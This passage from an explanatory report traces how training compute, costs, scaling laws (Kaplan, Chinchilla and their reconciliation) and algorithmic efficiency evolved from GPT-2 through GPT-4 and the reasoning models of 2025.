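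None of this affects GPT-3's figure, and GPT-4's figure does not depend on test scores. But many charts of training compute over time mix all three kinds of estimate, usually without marking which is which.

### Two very different jumps

OpenAI's compute grew by a large factor both times, but over very different lengths of time.

| Step | Time between announcements | Growth in training compute | Growth per year | Doubling time |
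|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 15 months | about 80 to 160 times | roughly 30 to 60 times | just over 2 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | about 67 times | about 4.5 times | 5.5 months |

The range in the first row reflects GPT-2 estimates from 2 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second row uses the central estimate for GPT-4. Using the ends of Epoch's 90 percent interval instead gives growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 of between 3.2 and 5.8 times a year. No reasonable choice of estimates makes the two rates similar.

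The first jump is less surprising given that GPT-2 was a small project compared with the largest computations of the time. According to Rahman and colleagues, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which play the board game Go, had both passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and no earlier system had used even a tenth as much compute. Most of that computation went into simulating games for the systems to learn from. No language model reached the same scale until 2020, when Google's Meena did, a few months before GPT-3.

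OpenAI had also trained a system with much more compute than GPT-2. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, took 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, at least 16 times as much as GPT-2 on the usual estimates. GPT-3 took less than five times as much as OpenAI Five. Among language models, T5-11B had already closed much of the gap in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3 by late 2019. The 80- to 160-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 therefore reflects OpenAI moving its largest training effort from games to text more than a sudden change in how much compute anyone could afford.

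Epoch AI fitted trends to the training compute of the ten largest language models at each date. It found that growth slowed around the middle of 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, though the change could plausibly have come anywhere from April 2019 to December 2021. After that, the compute used for these models grew about 5 times a year. For the largest AI models of every kind, Epoch found growth of 4.2 times a year after 2018. It summarizes the recent trend as 4 to 5 times a year, and the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 works out to a yearly rate in the middle of that range.

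Starting from GPT-3, Epoch's trend of 4 to 5 times growth a year gives about 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of March 2023. GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ falls within that range, though the match is less impressive because Epoch fitted the trend to data that included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models in general and 6.9 times for the largest ones. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those two rates would have given 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the GPT-4 estimate but spans almost a factor of nine.

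A more famous trend predicted GPT-4's compute much less accurately. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing by a factor of about 11.5 a year. At that rate, compute would have doubled ten times in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have used about 1,000 times as much as GPT-3 rather than the actual figure of about 67 times.

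Epoch tentatively suggests that early growth was fast because researchers were using so little of the existing hardware. A team could raise its compute tenfold by borrowing more machines. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, it needed a large, dedicated cluster, which takes time and money to build.

In *Scaling AI*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) drew a stronger conclusion from the slowdown. The gaps between GPT models had roughly doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and Lohn took this as a sign that diminishing returns were already reducing the appetite for larger models. Epoch found the same break in the data, but growth then held steady instead of continuing to slow. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, which implies growth of about 5 times a year.

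### More chips, better chips and larger budgets

Most of the extra computation from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from using more chips for longer. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The A100 is 2.5 times as fast, which leaves a factor of about 27 in the increase that chip speed doesn't explain.

OpenAI did not say how many V100s it used for GPT-3 or for how long, but the total can be estimated. Epoch assumed that ImageGPT, an image model OpenAI trained on the same chip in 2020, used 30 percent of the chip's peak speed. At that rate, GPT-3 would have needed about 97,000 chip-days, equivalent to 3,200 chips running for a month. GPT-4 reportedly used 25,000 chips for 95 days, which is 2.4 million chip-days, or about 24 times as many. Slightly better use of the chips would account for the rest.

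Longer training runs contributed a little to the growth across the industry. Cottier and colleagues cite growth in training times of about 1.2 times a year. They also estimate that the computation a dollar's worth of chips can perform rises by about 1.4 times a year, and that the cost of the largest training runs has risen 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Together, cheaper computation and larger budgets would give growth of about 3.3 times a year. This is somewhat below 4 to 5 times a year, probably in part because the 1.4 figure leaves out the gains from switching to less precise numbers, which let the same chip do more operations per second. On these figures, developers' willingness to spend more contributed more to the growth than progress in chips did.

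The cost figures for individual models need some care, because people use the word for several different things.

| Model | Reported cost | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tens of thousands of dollars | Komatsuzaki's estimate for training, 2019 |
| GPT-3 | single-digit millions | Lohn's figure for training |
| GPT-4 | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues' estimate for hardware wear and energy in the final run |
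| GPT-4 | $100 million | OpenAI's claim, as Lohn reports it |
| GPT-4 | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues' estimate for buying the hardware |

The three GPT-4 figures contradict each other less than they appear to. Cottier and colleagues got $40 million by counting only the value that the chips lost during the training run, since their owner goes on using them afterwards. They assumed that chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year as better ones appear. At that rate, a 95-day run uses up about 8 percent of what the hardware is worth at the start of the run, and the A100 was no longer new by then. Their estimate includes the cost of energy but not of experiments or salaries.

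Those omissions are large. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including their company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost of GPT-4 and three other models, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. For GPT-4, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. A full bill of about $100 million is therefore quite plausible, although Lohn does not say what OpenAI's number included.

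Estimates of training cost based on cloud companies' public rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those based on wear. Cottier and colleagues think this overstates what the leading developers paid, since most of them own their chips or have private deals. Both methods give a similar rate of growth, 2.5 times a year with cloud prices and 2.4 times with wear.

The $800 million up-front cost of the chips mattered most to anyone hoping to compete with OpenAI in 2023. A company could spread that cost over many models and years of service to customers, but somebody had to buy all 25,000 chips before training could begin. Cottier and colleagues found that the up-front cost had also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and expected that only the best-funded organizations would be able to keep up.

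## Scaling laws: why developers expected larger models to be better

A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips wants to know what it will get for the money. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-4, its researchers could answer part of that question with a scaling law, a formula they fitted to the losses of much smaller models and used to predict the loss of the large one.

### The power laws of 2020

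Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the best-known early scaling laws in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The results fell close to straight lines on a chart with logarithmic axes.

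A straight line on such a chart is a power law. For a model with N parameters and as much text as it can use, the fitted law was:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The large constant depends on details such as the vocabulary, so the exponent is the informative part. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million to two million parameters or from one billion to two billion.

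| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with ample text | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens, with a large enough model | 0.095 | 20% |
| Training compute, split in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

These returns are slow. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. But the trend for compute held across eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it levelling off at the top. A developer with ten times the budget could therefore expect a definite improvement in loss.

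The same experiments suggested how to use a given amount of compute. Large models needed less text than small ones to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer should train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with the usual practice of training until improvement had nearly stopped, this approach used 2.7 times the parameters and 65 percent less compute to reach the same loss.

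"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to compute^0.73, which leaves compute^0.27 for the number of tokens. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

### How GPT-3 followed the advice

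Brown and colleagues cited this analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. They trained each of the eight versions of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest version and 1.7 for the largest.

OpenAI made GPT-3 smaller than the formula recommended and trained it on more text. For GPT-3's compute, the formula gives between 400 and 500 billion parameters, depending on how one adjusts for batch size, and little more than 100 billion tokens. OpenAI may have been cautious, since a model that size would have been about 300 times as large as the largest Kaplan and colleagues had tested, or it may have chosen a smaller model because it was easier to run.

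GPT-3 also tested the power law. Some researchers doubted that increasing model size would keep improving results. Brown and colleagues quote an argument that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward", because doubling model size had recently added only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the missing last word of a passage. GPT-3 then beat the previous best score by 8 points without being shown any solved examples. Its loss stayed close to the power law as compute grew by two more orders of magnitude.

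Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that two of their predictions would conflict at larger scales. Their recipe added text so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance near there. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that amount, and training GPT-4, on the usual estimate, took 24 times that amount. The conflict could also have meant simply that the recipe used too little text.

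### Chinchilla

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to estimate the best split of computing power between model size and training text.

One method trained each of a set of model sizes for four different lengths of time. The researchers could then find which run had the lowest loss for any amount of compute. A second method fixed nine amounts of compute and trained models of many sizes with each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones saw too little text. The third method fitted one formula for loss to all the runs and used it to calculate which size would give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

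| Method | Best size grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss among runs of different lengths | compute^0.50 | compute^0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed compute | compute^0.49 | compute^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | compute^0.46 | compute^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | compute^0.73 | compute^0.27 |

An exponent of 0.50 for both means that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much text. The first two methods in the table also gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, the large models of the day were far too big for their training text. Gopher was trained on about 1.1 tokens per parameter, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens and about 12 times the compute that OpenAI had used.

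They tested the claim by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion.

| Test (percent correct) | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
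| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA, the missing last word | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla did better than the larger Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. Running it also took about a quarter of the computation per token. DeepMind had also changed the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and slightly changed the mix of text, so the comparison did not isolate the effects of model size and amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test material. They also had only one pair of large models to compare. Still, Chinchilla won by a wide margin on most tests with a quarter of the parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that size matters most.

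### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule suited to about 130 billion tokens even when judging much shorter runs, so those runs ended before they could benefit from a low rate.

This turned out to be a minor factor. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then corrected its method one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. Its starting exponent for model size was about 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size.

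| Correction, added in turn | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Count the work of the final layer, which produces the list of probabilities | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising | 0.60 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting for each model | 0.50 |

The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was more than the smallest ones needed in total. Those models had to be trained on extra text to finish it, so small models seemed to need a lot of text, and the amount needed seemed to grow slowly with scale. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run changed the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

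Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to leaving out embeddings while studying small models, in which embeddings are a large share of the parameters. They trained five tiny models and analyzed the same runs twice. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, later found that how parameters were counted made little difference once they had tuned each model thoroughly. In models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they could not detect a scaling law after trying only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one after trying 256.

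Researchers still disagree about how much each mistake contributed. They have much less doubt about the correct exponents, since Porian's and Pearce's teams both got results close to Chinchilla's. The mistakes were expensive for developers who had copied GPT-3's proportions.

### A worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs makes the cost of GPT-3's proportions visible. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, it is:

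loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited text. For GPT-3, N is 1.75 × 10¹¹ and D is 3 × 10¹¹:

1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
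|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| GPT-3's compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 0.093 | 0.178 | 1.96 |

These losses are for DeepMind's text and tokens, so they may not match OpenAI's measurements, but their proportions are still informative. GPT-3's text penalty is four times its size penalty, and Gopher's predicted loss is only 0.01 lower than GPT-3's despite its extra 105 billion parameters. Even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.94, about the same as Chinchilla's.

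Chinchilla used 1.8 times GPT-3's compute, so the last row, which matches GPT-3's compute, is a fairer comparison. The model size in that row assumes that training takes six operations per parameter per token. With 20 tokens per parameter (D = 20N), training takes 120N² operations. Setting that equal to GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations gives 51 billion parameters and about 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI could have achieved a lower loss with the same compute by training a model less than a third the size of GPT-3.

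Minimizing this formula at GPT-3's compute gives about 25 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens, or more than 80 tokens per parameter rather than 20. The predicted loss is 1.95, compared with 1.96 at a ratio of 20, so the choice of ratio makes little difference to the loss. The mismatch was still a sign of an error in the fitting.

### The disputed constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the mistake without having the original data. They opened the file of a chart in the DeepMind paper, read off the position and color of each dot, and converted these into model sizes, compute and losses for 240 runs. Fitting the same type of formula gave them:

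loss = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues printed the exponent for text as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the text penalty by about 13 percent for a typical run in their data. More seriously, their fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, as one of DeepMind's lead researchers later confirmed. This also explained their implausibly small margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

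The corrected formula's best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. But the correction also makes GPT-3 look less wasteful. The predicted losses become 2.01 for GPT-3, 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for the 51-billion-parameter alternative. A model trained at 20 tokens per parameter would have needed about 60 percent of GPT-3's compute to match its loss, rather than the roughly 40 percent implied by the published constants. An infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's text would now have a slightly lower predicted loss than Chinchilla.

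The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also imprecise. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

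OpenAI used a scaling law to predict the result of GPT-4's training run. Trying out many settings on a model that large was impractical, so the company wanted training methods that behaved the same way at every scale, and an accurate prediction was evidence that its methods did.

OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method and fitted a curve of the form

loss = a × compute^b + c

where b is negative and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The largest of these models used one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On the usual estimate for GPT-4 that is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what GPT-2 took. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted its final loss on the company's own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

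OpenAI also tried to forecast performance on HumanEval, which is easier to interpret than the loss on the company's own code. HumanEval is a set of programming problems whose answers are short Python functions, checked by automatic tests. OpenAI found that the negative logarithm of a model's chance of passing a problem, averaged over the problems, fell roughly as a power law in compute. It extended this trend to GPT-4 from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

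OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems because small models almost never solved them, which left no usable pass rate to extrapolate from. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The published chart covers the third-easiest group and shows that GPT-4's result closely matched the prediction. The predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

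The result was impressive, but outsiders have to take some of it on trust because OpenAI published the forecasts together with the outcomes, gave no values for a, b or c, and labelled the compute axis as a fraction of GPT-4's total. The method also excludes problems that small models never solve, so it cannot predict how larger models will do on them.

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a gamble and has to judge whether taking it was a good decision given the odds, even when luck produced the opposite result. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, which suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did well.

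### From loss to ability

Kaplan and colleagues had cautioned from the beginning that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability, and that it remained to be seen whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. They also had no theory to explain the power laws, which made it difficult to know when to trust them.

Lower loss has usually gone with higher task scores, as it did for GPT-3 and Chinchilla, but predicting a particular score is much harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how loss relates to task performance, and found that the relationship closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely.

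Test scores are harder to predict than loss, partly because of how tests turn probabilities into scores. On a multiple-choice question, a model can give the right answer more probability than before and still get no credit, because a wrong option has gained even more. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies shifts in probability among the wrong options, which the loss does not measure, as the main source of unpredictability in such tests.

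Usefulness also depends on post-training, as InstructGPT had shown, and none of these formulas include it.

Scaling laws do not measure how dangerous a model is. Hoffmann and colleagues checked for one kind of harm by generating 25,000 passages with Chinchilla and scoring them with a program that detects insults, threats and other toxic language. Although Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, its average toxicity score was 0.087 against Gopher's 0.081, a difference they considered negligible. They did not test whether Chinchilla could help someone write malicious software or run a fraud, and they could not have learned this from a curve of loss against compute.

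## Effective compute: why the same training compute can buy different capability

A scaling law holds for one way of training a model. When researchers find a better way, the same compute produces a better model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on the MMLU exam questions, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

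Effective compute puts a number on such improvements:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute an older method would have needed for the same result. Suppose a developer reaches a certain loss with 10²⁴ FLOP, and better methods then halve the compute required every eight months. After a year, or one and a half halvings, the same loss takes 10²⁴ / 2^1.5, or 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer who still uses the full 10²⁴ FLOP gets a better model. Its raw training compute is the same as the first model's, but its effective compute is 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the older method would have needed to match it.

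### The eight-month estimate

The halving time in that example comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, the Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia. About 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and perplexity that the analysis needed. They used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

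Their method starts from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from parameters N and training tokens D. They let both quantities count for more with each passing year:

effective parameters = N × e^(a × years since the start)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years since the start)

If a were 0.5, for instance, a model would perform as well as one 65 percent larger from a year earlier. Ho and colleagues fitted a and b to the recorded losses. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

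The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6. Even the narrower interval leaves a lot of room once it compounds. This is what it implies for the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when raw training compute grew about 67-fold:

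| Halving time | Efficiency gain in 34 months | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 188 times | about 12,600 times |
| 8.4 months | 17 times | about 1,100 times |
| 14.3 months | 5 times | about 350 times |

Ho and colleagues still credited most of the progress to scale. They estimated that better methods multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while raw compute grew about a million-fold. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the reduction in perplexity to larger models and more text, including 93 percent of the reduction between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

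The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain close to that size. Better methods and bigger budgets tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also assumes that every developer in a given year had equally good methods. One of the study's researchers later called this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's newsletter. The economist Parker Whitfill had argued that it could make progress look up to nine times faster than it was, which the newsletter described as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The newsletter's best guess was still that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

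### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modeling before it and reads text strictly one token after another. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so estimates that multiply improvements are probably too high.

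Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023.

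| Change | Efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between size and text | 3.7 times |
| Improvements worth the same at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, an amount of compute within reach of a hobbyist, the total gain might be only 20-fold. The large developers therefore got far more out of the same published ideas than anyone with much less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that even a large future improvement in algorithms would bring limited gains until developers had enough training compute to use it.

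A thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows why this is a problem for the eight-month estimate. In it, everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then stops inventing anything and only buys more chips. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would keep growing with scale, so a study that measured progress over time would report steadily improving algorithms, even though nobody had improved one since 2018.

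The choice of baseline can determine whether efficiency appears to grow at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

For the GPT series, the dense transformer is the more useful baseline, because OpenAI had already switched to it before GPT-2. Without the factor of 352, the gain is 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10 times, and GPT-3 already had some of that gain. The 8.4-month halving time would instead give a gain of 57 times over the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Raw compute grew at least 5,000-fold over the same period, so it accounts for most of the growth in effective compute on either estimate.

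Epoch AI objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their experiments over about five orders of magnitude, and they acknowledge that a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the total considerably. They also ran no experiments on training text, which may have mattered more than anything they tested.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven published model designs with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, the improvement in text had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 12.0, and the improvement in model design had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. Part of the gain from text came from better filtering, for example with a program trained to recognize the pages that improve a model's performance. The experiment was small, and careful filtering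 may matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text without losing much. Patel and Han also think many design changes were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a test at this scale would not reveal.

Falling training costs reflect cheaper hardware as well as all of these improvements. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. A recent program called nanochat can train a model for $73 that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software that uses the chips better, and 8 from better training text. The breakdown is guesswork, and its writer admits to having no experience of training language models. On these figures, the gain in effective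 compute would be only about 40-fold, because cheaper chips and faster software save money without reducing the number of operations.

### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

Neither efficiency study covers post-training, which can make a model much more useful for very little compute. The best evidence from the GPT-3 period is InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail.

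About 40 contractors did the work behind InstructGPT. The example answers covered about 13,000 prompts, and for each of many others the contractors ranked between four and nine answers. The model that learned to predict their preferences had 6 billion parameters and gave each answer a score, such that:

chance that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

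An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being the one people prefer, and a two-point lead raises that to 88 percent. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to raise these scores, it penalized the model for straying too far from the version trained on the written examples, because maximizing the score without limit can produce answers that score well but read badly.

The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3 when they compared responses to requests from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. That fell to 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen set of examples before each request, so better prompting would have closed part of the gap.

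Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the test favored InstructGPT because the raters had helped train it or because the requests came from people using earlier versions of it. Other raters who had produced no training data had similar preferences, and so did raters judging requests that customers had originally sent to plain GPT-3. The raters were still a small group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and those who had helped with the training agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time.

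The mix of requests probably helped the small model too. About 57 percent of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which depend heavily on understanding the instruction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a plain GPT-3 of the same size. Post-training also lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, though OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. The efficiency gain therefore depends heavily on the measure, since post-training outweighed a hundredfold difference in size in raters' judgments but was slightly harmful on some tests.

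### Compute spent on the answer

Developers can also improve results without more training compute by letting a trained model do more computation for each answer. A model of GPT-3's size would need about 10¹⁴ operations for a 300-token answer and 2 × 10¹⁵ for one with 6,000 tokens of reasoning.

Extra tokens help only if the model uses them well. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, was the first of the reasoning models. Reinforcement learning trains these models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. It rewards chains of steps that lead to correct results, so it works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.

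Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the benefit of reasoning models as an equivalent increase in training compute. Epoch fitted a curve of test score against pre-training compute (the compute for the main run, before post-training) for OpenAI's GPT models. Based on this curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Other tests and models gave factors from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Yet the reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built on.

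That tenfold gain comes partly from training and partly from using more compute for each answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning uses 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Epoch compared the model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that reasoning training was the main difference between them, and found that the new training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally.

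Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined, and reasoning models gained little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Most tests have clear right answers, so test results probably make reasoning look more widely useful than it is.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has also fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, because of competition, better hardware and more efficient models. Distillation probably explains much of that fall, and it complicates any count of training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's BERT using 3 percent of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30 times leaves out the compute Google had already used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made.

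### Training runs after GPT-4

By 2025, a model's training compute was no longer a good guide to its rank among the leading models. Epoch AI gives the following estimates:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 | low precision |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | low precision |
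| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | speculative |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | high precision |

Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 may well be too low, because Epoch inferred it from test scores, and that method gives an underestimate for any model that performs unusually poorly for the compute used to train it. GPT-4.5 could be such a model, since Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing.

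According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

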